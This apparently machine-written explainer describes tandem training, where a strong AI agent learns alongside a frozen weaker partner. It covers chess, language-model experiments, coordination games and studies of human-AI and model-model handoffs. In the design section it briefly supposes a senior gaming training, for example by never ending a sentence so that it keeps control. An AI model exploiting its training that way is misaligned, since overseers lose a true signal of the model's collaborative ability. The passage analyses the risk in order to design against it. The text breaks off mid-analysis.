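# Tandem training: teaching AI agents to succeed alongside weaker, human-like partners

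## What tandem training is

Tandem training is a form of reinforcement learning in which the agent being trained shares each attempt at a task with a fixed and usually weaker partner, and the two receive a single joint reward. It aims to produce AI systems that stay useful when a less capable person or system has to take over part of the work. There are three main papers so far, on chess (2024), grade-school arithmetic (2025) and competition mathematics (2026).

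In the chess version, from *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024), two programs play on the same side. One, Leela, is an open-source engine of superhuman strength. The other, Maia, imitates human amateurs, and the version used in most of the experiments plays at around the 20th percentile of players on the website Lichess. A fair coin flip before each move decides which program moves, and the two cannot consult. A second pair plays the opposing side under the same rule. A brilliant move by Leela is worth little if it needs a precise follow-up, because half the time Maia will make the next move.

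In reinforcement learning, a program's policy is its rule for choosing what to do. In a game, the policy assigns a probability to each legal move in a given position. One complete game is a rollout, and its result, say 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, is the reward. Reinforcement learning generates many rollouts and adjusts the policy so that the actions in well-rewarded rollouts become more probable. Nobody has to label individual moves as good or bad, because the results of thousands of games give a noisy indication of which moves are good. Leela became strong through self-play, which is reinforcement learning with copies of the agent as partners or opponents. Unlike Leela's self-play, tandem training hands positions from the agent to a much weaker player to continue on its behalf.

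### The procedure

West, Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *Tandem Training for Language Models*, carried the idea over from chess to models that write text. Jiao, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, then combined it with a standard recipe for training reasoning models. Without the particulars of any one task, the procedure is this:

1. Choose a senior, which is the agent to train, and a junior, which is its partner. Freeze the junior, so that nothing in it changes during training.
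2. Begin a rollout. At each handoff point (a move in chess, a new word in a written solution) a random draw decides who acts next. Both partners see everything produced so far, whichever of them produced it.
3. Score the finished rollout as a whole, regardless of who did what.
4. Update the senior so that its actions in successful rollouts become more probable. Leave the junior alone.
5. Repeat, with new rollouts from the updated senior and the same junior.

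Jiao and colleagues give the update in exact form. Let $y$ be a finished rollout and $r(y)$ its reward. Let $a_t$ be the partner that acts at step $t$, let $h_t$ be everything that came before that step, and let $\pi_\theta$ be the senior's policy, with adjustable parameters $\theta$. The change in $\theta$ that most quickly raises the expected joint reward points in the direction

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[r(y)] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\,r(y)\sum_{t:\,a_t=\text{senior}}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid h_t)\Big],$$

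where the average runs over rollouts that the two partners produce together. The sum covers the senior's steps alone, because only those depend on $\theta$. The junior's steps matter through $r(y)$. If the senior writes something that the junior tends to continue wrongly, more of those rollouts fail, and the senior's part in them earns no reinforcement.

West and colleagues illustrate the intended effect with a proof that the first $n$ natural numbers add up to $n(n+1)/2$. A strong model might start by defining a generating function, an advanced technique that works here but that a weaker collaborator may be unable to continue. It could also start a proof by induction, which far more collaborators can continue. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards both openings equally if the strong model can finish both proofs. When a weak partner writes half the words, the induction opening should succeed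 more often. The trainer doesn't have to define clarity, list techniques to avoid, or know how the two models differ.

West and colleagues call a partial solution intelligible to another agent if that agent could continue it, at least for a few steps, without causing failure. They call the underlying property handoff robustness, meaning how reliably the work still succeeds when parts of it are handed to the junior. Jiao and colleagues are more cautious about what such success proves. The junior may have used the senior's reasoning, but the senior may also have repaired the junior's errors, the two may have divided the labour, or the junior may have worked out part of the problem independently. This caution seems right, and it matters most when the aim is oversight, because an agent that can continue a line of reasoning could still miss a mistake in it.

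The chess paper fits the five steps only loosely. Hamade and colleagues built three seniors but trained only one, on a fixed set of 10,000 games that Leela–Maia teams had already played. The language-model work added the repetition in step 5, where the senior generates fresh rollouts as it improves.

### Design choices

The senior adapts to its partner, so the choice of junior determines what "compatible" means. In chess, the junior was Maia. West and colleagues used a general-purpose language model without the senior's extra training in arithmetic, and in some experiments gave it instructions in another language. Jiao and colleagues used a frozen copy of the senior's own starting point, so the partners start out equally capable and differ only as the senior improves. Both groups suggest training with a varied pool of juniors, but neither reports doing so.

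The rate at which control switches between partners can vary. Where the partners take turns, all three papers use a fair coin at each step in training, so each partner takes half the steps on average and keeps control for an average of two steps at a time. The switching is random because a senior could plan around the junior's turns if the schedule were predictable, and score well without becoming any easier to follow.

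Tandem setups also differ in how much each partner produces before control can change. In chess the natural unit is a move, although Hamade and colleagues also tried a variant, known as hand and brain, in which the senior names the type of piece and the junior picks the move. Language models write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and control could change after each token, word, sentence or paragraph. Jiao and colleagues chose words. If control could change only at the end of a sentence, the senior could keep it by never ending one, and reinforcement learning would be liable to lead it to do so as it grew stronger. Changing control at every token breaks up words before they are complete. Mathematical formulas can run on for a long stretch without a new word, so the researchers added a rule that forces a new coin flip after 32 tokens without one.

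The last choice is whether to include the junior's output in the loss, the quantity that training is meant to reduce. The formula above leaves it out, and so do Jiao and colleagues. West and colleagues included the junior's words in their main experiments, so their senior also learned to imitate the junior's part of every successful solution. The chess senior likewise trained on both players' moves, and a variant that learned only from Leela's moves played better alone and worse in the team. Including the junior's output makes the results harder to interpret. If a senior comes to write like its junior, the reason may be that this helps the team succeed, or it may just be that the senior was trained to imitate the junior's text.

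West and colleagues compare tandem training to dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a neural network during training so that the remaining parts do not rely on them too heavily. As with dropout, the interference stops when training ends, and the senior can then work alone or with a partner.

### Distillation, self-play and debate

Three better-known methods also involve a second model or a weaker party. Distillation trains the weaker model, typically to imitate the strong one, which stays fixed. In self-play, the partner or opponent is a copy of the agent, at or near its own level, whereas the junior in tandem training stays at its starting level. In debate, a proposal for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, a weaker judge only decides which system has argued better, whereas the tandem junior does part of the task instead of judging.

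### Stand-ins for people

Most of this research is ultimately meant to produce agents that work well with people, but people are impractical to train with. The senior that Jiao and colleagues selected for their main results had gone through 120 training steps of 128 rollouts each, or 15,360 written solutions, and control could switch at almost every word. Researchers therefore often replace the person in training or testing with a human proxy, a model trained to imitate human behaviour.

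Maia is the best-developed example in this literature. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues (2020) designed it to predict the move a human at a given skill level will play, rather than to find the best move. They used the neural-network design behind the chess engine Leela, but trained it on games between people instead of self-play. They also removed the search through future positions that strong engines rely on, so Maia's move is the network's direct prediction. According to the University of Toronto team behind the project, there are nine versions, for players rated from 1100 to 1900, each trained on 12 million games.

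A weakened strong engine is a poor stand-in for a human player, though it would have been easier to make. When the Toronto team limited how far ahead Stockfish, a leading conventional engine, could look, the weakened versions matched human moves only about 35 to 40% of the time. Even the version that looked a single move ahead predicted 1900-rated players better than 1100-rated ones. Its play resembled good chess with noise added. Each Maia is most accurate for players near the rating it trained on, and Maia 1100 matches more than half the moves of 1100-rated players. When a person makes a serious blunder, Maia predicts the exact blunder more than a quarter of the time. This is useful for tandem training because a senior that will work with amateurs needs practice with the mistakes they make.

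With a match rate of a little over half, Maia still differs from the person on many moves. No model could match every move, because the same player may choose differently when the same position comes up twice. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports a match rate of 57.1% for the newer Maia-3, against 51.6% for the original Maia models on the same test positions. The 2024 tandem experiments used the older models.

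Maia may also be less human-like when it shares play with Leela. It learned from games in which people made all the moves, and when Leela makes half of them, Maia may face positions that amateurs seldom reach. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) tests for this by comparing the two engines' recommendations in games that a Maia–Leela team played against Stockfish. Maia's choices still showed most of the known human biases examined, but not the reluctance to retreat, as Maia was no more averse to backward moves than Leela was. So Maia in a team is still recognisably human-like, though perhaps less so than its match rate in ordinary games suggests.

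Language models have no counterpart to Maia. Jiao and colleagues want juniors calibrated to particular levels of human skill, and they describe the lack of good proxies as the current bottleneck. The juniors in both language-model papers are weaker models, and neither paper claims that they resemble people of any particular ability.

West and colleagues have a separate reason for accepting such partners. They are concerned about AI systems whose reasoning people can no longer follow, and an experiment on this seems to require a system stronger than people. Chess has had such systems for two decades. For mathematical reasoning, West and colleagues instead used a stronger but still subhuman model in place of the superhuman system, and a weaker model in place of the person. This preserves the difference in capability and lets researchers study it with small models and problems whose answers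 a computer can check.

Using a small language model in place of a person assumes that the size of the skill gap matters more than what kind of agent the weaker partner is. Chess gives some reason to doubt this. Seniors built to play with Maia lost when their partner was a weakened Stockfish of about the same strength, which suggests they had adapted to Maia's style as well as its level. A person may differ from a small language model at least as much as Maia differs from Stockfish.

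There are therefore two separate questions: whether tandem training makes an agent a better partner for the junior it trained with, and whether the improvement carries over to people. The three tandem-training papers provide direct evidence only about artificial partners, because none of them had a person take the junior's place. Hamade and colleagues name experiments with human chess players as a natural next step. The available evidence about people comes from related training methods.

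## Why the strongest solo player can be a poor partner

Reinforcement learning adjusts an agent so as to maximise some quantity, called its objective. When an agent trains alone, the objective is the average reward it earns when it makes every choice itself. In tandem training it is the average reward when a random draw decides who makes each choice. With $q$ for the junior's chance of winning each draw, and the rest of the notation as before, the two objectives are

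$$J_{\text{solo}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[r(y)],\qquad J_{\text{tandem}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim M_q}[r(y)].$$

On the left, the senior's policy $\pi_\theta$ produces the whole rollout. On the right, $M_q$ stands for rollouts that the senior and junior produce together. The reward $r$ is the same in both, but the best action may differ.

### A worked example

Suppose the senior must choose between two chess moves, and that a coin flip then decides which partner plays out the rest of the game. Move A starts a sharp attack that works only with exact follow-up moves. Move B is solid and easy to play. Their chances of winning are:

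| | Senior continues | Junior continues | Fair coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move A | 95% | 40% | 67.5% |
| Move B | 85% | 75% | 80% |

An agent that always plays its own follow-up should choose A, but if a fair coin decides whether the agent or the junior plays it, B is better by a wide margin. If the junior plays the follow-up with probability $q$, A wins with probability $0.95-0.55q$ and B with probability $0.85-0.10q$, so B is better once $q$ exceeds only 2/9, or about 22%.

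Solo and tandem training reward different moves here because A is better if the senior continues and B is better if the junior does. If one move were better whoever continued, both kinds of training would reward it. How much solo training hurts a team therefore depends on how often such choices come up in the task. They seem to be common in chess. Hamade and colleagues note that human players routinely take an engine's recommended move and then find that they can't follow it up.

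In a real tandem game, a new coin flip comes before every move, so the percentages in the table would be averages over later flips. These repeated flips make long, precise plans especially risky. If a plan needs three exact moves in a row from one side, the senior gets to make all three only one time in eight. Otherwise, the junior has to find at least one of them.

One of the three seniors in the chess paper makes this calculation explicitly, with no training. For each candidate move, the program considers the opposing team's reply and its own team's next move. Either the strong or the weak player on each team might make these moves, which gives four combinations. The program averages the chance of winning over all four and picks the candidate with the highest average. This requires a model of each of the other three players and many calls to chess engines. Tandem training is meant to build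 a similar preference into the senior's policy, so that the senior doesn't need those models when it plays.

The same conflict can arise when the weaker partner only takes advice. *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) studies a person who can either accept an AI system's answer or work out the answer alone. In one of its cases, a correct decision earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1. The person is always right when working alone but loses half a point for the effort. A rational person who trusts the system's stated confidence should accept only answers with at least 75% confidence. Below that level, the person ignores the system's answer, so its accuracy there doesn't affect the score. The team can therefore score higher with a system that is less accurate on cases the person will solve alone anyway, if that makes it both confident and right on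 more cases.

A simple classifier trained for the team's benefit was right about 69% of the time on a synthetic dataset designed to show this, compared with 86% for one trained for accuracy. Even so, it raised the team's expected score from 0.52 to more than 0.60. The results on real data were much weaker. The expected score depends on the classifier's own confidence, and when Bansal and colleagues scored the decisions by their actual outcomes instead, the team-trained classifiers did worse on all four real-world datasets, which covered credit, reoffending and hospital deaths. The experiments also used a formula to simulate the person rather than testing human participants. The paper shows that the most accurate system need not be the best teammate, but it doesn't show that training for the team reliably produces a better one.

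### Less skill, or different conventions

Move A fails with the junior because the junior isn't good enough to follow it up. Equally skilled partners can also fail if they have settled on different conventions, as when one driver keeps left and the other keeps right.

A matching game shows this even when skill plays no part. Two players separately choose heads or tails, and each gets 1 point if they match and nothing otherwise. Suppose an agent trains by self-play and chooses heads with probability $x$. Its copy has the same probability, so the expected reward is $x^2+(1-x)^2$. This is lowest at $x=1/2$ and rises to the maximum of 1 at $x=0$ and $x=1$. Training therefore amplifies any slight initial preference, so an agent that starts out favoring tails ends up choosing tails every time.

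People don't choose heads and tails equally often. *anchoring for coordination*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, describes a trial by the economist Thomas Schelling in which 16 of 22 people in one role and 15 of 22 in the other chose heads. An agent that always chose tails would have matched about 30% of them. It would score perfectly with a copy of itself but do worse with people than if it had chosen at random. The trial was small and this account is second-hand, but the argument only requires that people favor one side. More self-play wouldn't help, because the agent already has the highest possible self-play score.

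When two people win by naming the same side of a coin, heads stands out even though the payoffs don't favour it. Schelling called such choices focal points, which stand out because of what people share outside the game. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, considered what agents could do without any shared background. In one example, two players each pull one of ten levers and earn a reward only if they pull the same one. Nine levers pay 1 point and the tenth pays 0.9. Self-play agents settled on one of the 1-point levers and scored perfectly with their training partners, but failed completely when paired with agents from separate training runs. Two strangers who each pick a 1-point lever at random can expect only 0.11 points. The 0.9 lever is the sensible choice because it is the only one both players can single out, but self-play would never select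 it.

Their training method, other-play, gets agents to choose it. During training, the interchangeable options are randomly relabelled for each partner separately, so the pair can't benefit from agreeing on an arbitrary one. This helps agents coordinate with partners trained the same way, but several different policies can be equally good under other-play, so even these partners may choose different ones. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) adds a tie-breaking rule to address this.

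Human partners pose a harder problem, since they do have conventions. *Symmetry-Breaking Augmentations for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2024) points out that methods like other-play avoid specialised conventions and so fail with partners that use them. In the heads-or-tails game, other-play has no odd option to choose, so it can't beat 50%. An agent that had learned people's preference could match about 70% of them.

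In a more complex task, a convention may be much harder for an outsider to work out. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game, players can't see their own cards and rely on each other's hints. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) describes agents that learned to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that a partner's newest card was playable, which no person would immediately guess.

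Tandem training can deal with both kinds of mismatch, because a frozen junior has fixed habits as well as a fixed level of skill. If the junior chooses heads 70% of the time and the senior chooses heads with probability $x$, the senior's expected reward is $0.7x+0.3(1-x)$, which is highest when the senior always chooses heads, whatever its initial lean. But training with a junior that favoured tails would lead the senior to choose tails, making it a worse partner for most people. Updating the junior as well could bring back the arbitrary agreements of self-play. West and colleagues suggest that training both partners may require extra constraints to stop private codes from emerging.

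When an agent works badly with people, the remedy depends on whether the cause is a gap in skill or a difference in conventions. Adapting to a less skilled partner may mean giving up some solo strength, as with moves A and B, while switching from tails to heads sacrifices none. Pairing the agent with an equally strong one from a separate training run is one way to tell the causes apart, because a failure there can't be due to a lack of skill. A person is likely to differ from the agent in both skill and conventions.

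### Competition and cooperation

Self-play produced superhuman programs in chess, Go and poker, even though their human opponents were unfamiliar and less skilled. Carroll and colleagues argue that self-play works in these games because they are competitive. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, an agent can safely assume that its opponent will play perfectly, but it is dangerous to assume the same of a partner who shares its reward.

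Two small games illustrate this. In both, the agent moves first and a person replies. In the competitive game, the agent picks the branch where a perfect opponent would hold it to 3 points. The person makes a mistake and the agent gets 7. In the cooperative game, the agent picks the branch that leads to 8 points if the person gives the best reply. The person gives the other reply and both get 1, the worst result in the game.

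The reason is general. Let $u(m,n)$ be the agent's reward when it chooses $m$ and the other player replies with $n$. Planning against a perfect opponent and planning with a perfect partner mean choosing $m$ to achieve, respectively,

$$\max_m \min_n u(m,n)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \max_m \max_n u(m,n).$$

In a competitive game, an agent that plans for its opponent's most damaging reply gets at least the reward it expected, whatever the opponent does. In a cooperative game, the agent plans for its partner's best reply, so any other reply can only leave the reward the same or lower it. Hu and colleagues observe that the "inhuman" strategies self-play tends to produce may be an advantage when the aim is to trick the other player, but are less useful when the aim is to coordinate.

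A safe strategy is not always the best one, because an agent that expects perfect opposition may pass up chances to exploit a weak opponent. The floor also applies only to an exact solution of the game, which trained engines approximate.

However, systems trained by methods like self-play did well with human teammates in the video games Dota 2 and Capture the Flag. Carroll and colleagues reply that this may be due to the systems' individual ability rather than coordination with people. That is plausible where one strong player can do most of the work. In tandem training, individual ability can make up for poor coordination much less, because the junior takes about half the steps however able the senior is.

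Tandem chess combines both situations. The opposing team includes a strong engine, so strong replies are a reasonable assumption for Leela. But its self-play training also assumes that its own side's next move will be strong, which is false half the time.

Hamade and colleagues point out that tandem training also differs from most research on cooperation with people because the partners work one after the other on the same thing. In the cooking game Overcooked, which Carroll and colleagues used for their experiments, each player controls a separate cook and both work at once. The senior in tandem training may never have to avoid bumping into its partner, but it must leave its work in a state the partner can use.

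### How the junior changes what the senior learns

Carroll and colleagues trained an agent to cooperate with a model of human play by treating the model's choices as part of the environment, like the rules of the game. Tandem training treats the junior's choices the same way, so the senior's update, which the previous section gave without proof, contains no term for them.

To derive it, start with the probability of a rollout $y$ together with a record $a$ of who acted at each step:

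$$P_\theta(y,a)=\prod_t c_t(a_t)\,\pi_{a_t}(y_t\mid h_t).$$

Here $c_t(a_t)$ is the chance that partner $a_t$ has control at step $t$, given what has happened so far, and $\pi_{a_t}$ is that partner's policy. The expected reward is the sum of $r(y)P_\theta(y,a)$ over all possible rollouts and records. Since $\nabla_\theta P_\theta=P_\theta\nabla_\theta\log P_\theta$, its gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta J_{\text{tandem}}=\mathbb{E}\big[r(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log P_\theta(y,a)\big].$$

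The logarithm turns the product into a sum with one term for each coin flip and one for each action. The senior's parameters $\theta$ don't affect the coin or what the junior would do from a given point, so the derivatives of the terms for the coin flips and the junior's actions are zero. Only the derivatives for the senior's actions remain, and multiplying their sum by the joint reward gives the update formula from the previous section.

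The junior still has a large influence through $r(y)$. In the earlier example, let $x$ be the senior's probability of choosing move A. The derivative of the expected reward with respect to $x$ is the difference between the two moves' chances of winning, $0.10-0.45q$. This is $+0.10$ for an agent playing alone, so training makes A more likely, but with a fair coin it falls to $-0.125$ and training makes A less likely. The junior's moves add nothing to the sum, but they reverse its sign by changing which games the team wins. Jiao and colleagues also tested penalising the senior for drifting away from the junior's word choices, but that penalty does not measure whether the pair succeeds.

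The method can also leave the senior's good steps unrewarded, because a rollout may fail when the junior makes a careless slip unrelated to the senior's work. West and colleagues describe a single reward for the whole rollout as effective but coarse, and propose assigning credit and blame to the particular stretches of text where a handoff goes wrong.

As the junior's share of the steps approaches zero, the senior makes nearly every choice and the update becomes ordinary solo reinforcement learning, with little pressure to accommodate the junior. When the junior takes every step, the expected reward is the junior's solo score, and the senior learns nothing because the update has no senior choices to sum over.

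When the junior takes almost every turn, the senior still learns, but slowly, because it acts in only a few rollouts. It rarely gets more than one turn in a rollout, so its best action is the one that gives the junior the best chance of finishing alone. That chance is 75% after move B and 40% after move A, so move B is better. A senior trained this way might become good at giving a single hint while getting hardly any practice at sustaining its own line of work.

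### Continuing a solution and understanding it

The training objective rewards work that a junior can continue. To argue that this can make AI intelligible, proponents of tandem training equate being able to continue the work with understanding it. Hamade and colleagues consider a strong agent's actions interpretable exactly when a weaker agent can successfully continue from them. West and colleagues write that if the two models can build successful solutions together, the junior must understand the senior well enough to continue.

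This definition is useful because a computer can check whether it is met, and because it applies even when no explanation is available. Hamade and colleagues point out that a strong chess move may have no short explanation, since the evidence for it can lie in an enormous tree of possible continuations. A weaker player can still play on from the resulting position and show whether it is usable.

The equivalence is doubtful in both directions, though, as a claim about understanding. A student may follow every line of half a proof and still not see the next step. A junior may fully understand the senior's plan and then ruin it with an arithmetic slip. In both cases the handoff fails even though the work was intelligible.

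Success can also be misleading evidence that the junior understands the senior. Jiao and colleagues note that it can come from division of labour, error correction and partly independent reasoning. They measure how well the junior predicts the senior's text, but acknowledge that this doesn't establish understanding.

Telling these explanations apart requires experiments that change one part of the collaboration at a time. Independent reasoning is the easiest explanation to check. The junior would attempt each problem alone, then again with the senior's partial solution. If it did no better the second time, it gained nothing from the senior's work. The partial solution would have to stop well short of the answer, because otherwise the junior could improve by copying it without understanding it.

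*Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (2025) describes two tests that researchers could adapt to measure how much the junior uses the senior's guidance and how well the senior can repair the junior's mistakes. Both insert outside text into a model's chain of reasoning. The guidability test inserts a helpful step and checks whether the model can build on it. The recoverability test inserts a misleading step and checks whether the model can get back to its original, correct reasoning. Researchers could give the junior the guidability test with the senior's steps inserted, and give the senior the recoverability test with the junior's typical mistakes inserted. They could also make one handoff to the junior final, so that the senior never regains control. If the team's success rate then fell sharply on problems where the junior had plenty of guidance, the senior's repairs had probably been responsible for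 much of the team's earlier success.

Swapping the partners' turns could test the effect of division of labour. West and colleagues already did this for variety, generating two rollouts for each training problem and swapping heads and tails in the second coin sequence. If teams reliably succeeded under one sequence and failed under the other, success would depend on which partner happened to get the hard steps.

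A stricter test of whether the junior uses the senior's work would be to change a number in the senior's text just before a handoff. If the junior's later calculations used the altered number, it must have relied on what the senior wrote. This would be a good sign in a collaborator, but an overseer should have noticed the error.

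## How systems trained to perform alone fare with partners

The case for tandem training assumes that when AI systems are trained to perform alone, their strength in solo work does not carry over to joint work. This could mean only that a team scores below what its strongest member scores alone, or it could mean, much more boldly, that improving a system's solo performance makes it a worse partner. Most of the available evidence concerns the first claim. It comes mainly from separate experiments, because benchmarks still rank AI systems by how they perform alone. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) want to change that practice, as they explain in *Position*.

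### People advised by AI systems

The largest body of evidence concerns human partners. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments, reported in 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. They included only experiments that measured how well people did alone, the AI system did alone, and the two did together.

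To put different kinds of score on one scale, they used Hedges' $g$, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. On average, the human–AI combinations did much better than people alone ($g=0.64$, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.53 to 0.74), but slightly worse than the better of the human or the AI working alone ($g=-0.23$, interval −0.39 to −0.07).

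The average combines two opposite results. Where people were better than the AI system, the combination beat them by 0.46, but where the system was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same interface and an equally accurate system for different tasks. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the system 73%, and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the system 73%, and the two together 69%. A possible reason is that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the system, though the meta-analysis does not test this.

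The hotel reviews are the closer parallel to tandem training, where the AI system is usually the stronger partner. They fit the modest claim, but nothing here supports the bolder one. Combinations of people and AI gained more over people working alone when the AI system outperformed people ($g=0.74$), so the better systems were, if anything, more useful to the people they advised. Some of this may be because people who start out worse have more room to improve.

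Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that the design of these experiments made the results look worse than they need be. They re-examined the same 74 studies and recorded whether participants had a chance to learn how reliable the AI system was. Participants usually had very little chance, because the typical study was a single session with a median of 30 trials, no practice and no feedback on the right answer after each case. Only 10 studies gave feedback in any condition. Combinations with feedback averaged 0.12 above the better member, and those without it averaged 0.17 below. The estimated difference was 0.34, with a wide interval of −0.01 to 0.69.

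The contrast was larger where the system also explained its answers, at −0.31 without feedback and 0.30 with it. The figure with feedback comes from only 24 comparisons, and its interval includes zero. No study varied feedback while holding everything else fixed, so the studies that gave feedback may have differed from the rest in other ways, and Berger and colleagues call for experiments to settle this. If they are right about feedback, people can remove part of the deficit by adapting to the AI system, whereas in tandem training only the senior adapts.

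Most of this evidence concerns advice on decisions, not shared control. In more than 95% of the systems in the meta-analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI system's output, and about 85% of the comparisons involved choosing from a fixed set of options. Nobody had to continue work that the system had begun. About a tenth of the comparisons came from open-ended tasks, such as producing a text or an image, which seem closer to joint work. In these, the person and the system together did slightly better than the better of the two alone, but the interval (−0.09 to 0.48) included zero. Only three experiments assigned the person and the system separate parts of the task in advance, too few to support a conclusion.

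*Who Takes the Lead?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to shared control, though with only four participants, all co-authors. A language model and a person each had a marker in the same five-by-five maze, and the team succeeded when either marker reached the target. Only one marker could move per turn, and the model chose whether to move its own, recommend a direction that the person was free to ignore, or leave the move entirely to the person.

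Three of the four models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, solved nearly every such maze alone. These three chose the person's marker on about 80% of first moves when it was closer to the target, and almost never otherwise. The fourth, Command R, solved 22% of mazes alone and involved the person about equally often regardless of who was closer. So the models that did better alone also divided the work better. But the person's only advantage was a shorter route, which the model could work out from its map. Neither partner had to follow the other's reasoning, and whenever a model gave the person the first move, it also said where to go.

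### Pairs of language models

To measure how much performance a system loses when it works with a partner, researchers need a task it can do both alone and jointly. *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) uses a maze task. Two models each receive a text map of the same six-by-six maze with about half the squares hidden, and the two maps together show the whole maze. The models can exchange messages in any format for up to 50 turns, and they must agree on each move. For comparison, a single model solves the maze with either the full map or both partial maps. The score is the share of the distance to the goal that the solver covers, so reaching the goal earns 1, and ending farther away than the start earns less than 0.

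Davidson and colleagues first paired each of 32 models with a copy of itself. Although the partners were equally skilled, nearly all the models scored lower than they had alone, partly because of mismatched conventions. In one exchange between two copies of xAI's grok-3, one gave positions as row then column, and the other read them as column then row. The mismatch did not show at first because the start, (1,1), and the goal, (5,5), are the same under both conventions.

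The solo and joint conditions also differed in ways that had little to do with having a partner. A model working alone could review its whole route before submitting it, whereas a pair's move counted as soon as both agreed. Some apparent failures, including those of OpenAI's gpt-5 on the standard mazes, came from the software that extracted the answers. On larger mazes, up to ten by ten, gpt-5 did almost as well with its copy as alone. In general, larger models and those that reason at length before answering did better in pairs than small ones, the opposite of what the bolder claim would predict. Distilled models' performance dropped especially sharply in pairs.

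Pairs of unequal strength are closer to the tandem setting. When o3, a strong reasoning model from OpenAI, worked with the weaker gpt-4.1-mini, the pair scored lower than two copies of o3, even though o3 could veto any bad move. The average score was 0.77 when o3 opened the conversation and 0.62 when gpt-4.1-mini did. In the opening message that Davidson and colleagues reproduce, o3 laid out a coordinate system, fixed the starting position and asked for the information it lacked. When gpt-4.1-mini went first, o3 partly imitated its partner's looser style and stopped trying to establish the whole map.

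In a further test, o3 wrote only the opening message, and a second copy of the weaker model then replaced it. The two weak models did substantially better than they did unaided, although o3 had seen only half the map when it wrote the message and could not have given away the route. Bringing in o3 later to rescue the pair worked less well, and the longer the weak models had already talked, the less it could recover. Going first thus let o3 help a weaker partner without any extra training in how to do so.

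The best support for the bolder claim, that a model that does better alone can be a worse partner, comes from Google's Gemini models. The strongest, gemini-2.5-pro, tended to write short messages. These caused no trouble when it worked with a copy of itself, but they did when it worked with the much weaker gemini-2.5-flash-lite. The mid-strength gemini-2.5-flash, which wrote longer messages, scored higher with that weak partner than gemini-2.5-pro did. The example is clear, but it is only one case on one task.

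### Handing over unfinished work

In the mazes, each partner held information that the other needed. When one agent takes over a half-finished piece of software from another, most of what it needs is already in the files, and here the results look better for systems without tandem training. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentBaton*, stopped one model partway through a task and let another finish it, with the same files and a record of what the first had done. Control changed hands once. Their weaker model was Qwen 3.8 27B, which alone solved 29.2% of the tasks in DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software-engineering jobs. Its success rate roughly doubled when a stronger model began the work:

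| Stronger model | Alone | Begins, then Qwen finishes | Finishes after Qwen begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 61.1% | 61.1% (handoff at 30%) | 53.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 73.5% | 72.6% (handoff at 45%) | 50.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68.1% | 67.3% (handoff at 60%) | 67.3% |

The handoff points in the third column are shares of the stronger model's full solo attempt. In the last column, Qwen hands over after 75% of its own attempt. As in the mazes, a weak partner benefited more reliably when the stronger one started than when the stronger one took over late.

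The third column shows handoffs at favourable moments, and teams could solve fewer tasks when the handoff came earlier. When GPT-5.6 Sol handed over at 30% instead of 60%, the team solved only 56.6% of the tasks. To find out what had changed between handoff points, Li, Jiang and colleagues examined tasks where Qwen failed after one handoff and succeeded after the next. By the later point, the strong model had usually produced a substantial piece of work, tested or inspected it, and narrowed down what remained. In one task, fitting peaks in a spectrum, Qwen failed when it took over before GPT-5.6 Sol had worked out how the data encoded the horizontal axis, but succeeded when it took over afterwards.

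The stronger models were poor judges of when to hand over. When the researchers described the signs of a good moment to do so and told the models to act on them, Kimi K3 never handed over and GLM-5.3 did on 6 of 113 tasks. The researchers then trained a small separate model, AgentBaton, to recognise when to hand over. They tested it with 11 pairs of models on two benchmarks. In 12 of the 22 combinations, the pair either beat the stronger model alone or came within 5% of its accuracy.

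These findings suggest that weaker models can sometimes use the work of a model trained without them. They are less informative about cases where control switches often, because the strong model kept control until the hardest part was over and never had to build on what Qwen did next. In tandem training, coin flips decide which model has control, so the junior may get it in the middle of the hardest step.

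Sometimes an agent takes over with only a short summary of what came before. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, measured how this affects performance in 56 small text-based games with hidden rules. In one condition, a single agent played eight rounds and remembered everything. In the other, eight agents played one round each, and each left the next a note of at most 300 characters, enough to state all the rules of a game. Every agent in a chain was a copy of the same model, so the study tests the effect of the handoff rather than of a weaker partner.

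All six models scored lower in a chain of agents than as a single agent. On a scale from 0 to 5, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, averaged 4.12 over the last four rounds of a chain and 4.57 as a single agent. The other five models' scores dropped by 0.26 to 0.67. For most of the models, a chain of eight agents finished with about the same score a single agent had reached after four rounds.

Liu then split the loss into parts with two intermediate conditions. In one, each new agent received the complete record of earlier rounds instead of a note. In the other, it received a note, but the writer of the note could consult the complete record. Let $M$ be the score of the single agent, $F$ the score with the full record, $C$ the score with notes written from that record, and $R$ the score of the ordinary chain. Then

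$$M-R=(M-F)+(F-C)+(C-R).$$

For a model called gpt-6.1-sol, on the ten games where it lost most, these scores were 4.24, 4.29, 3.47 and 1.65, so that

$$2.59=-0.05+0.82+1.82.$$

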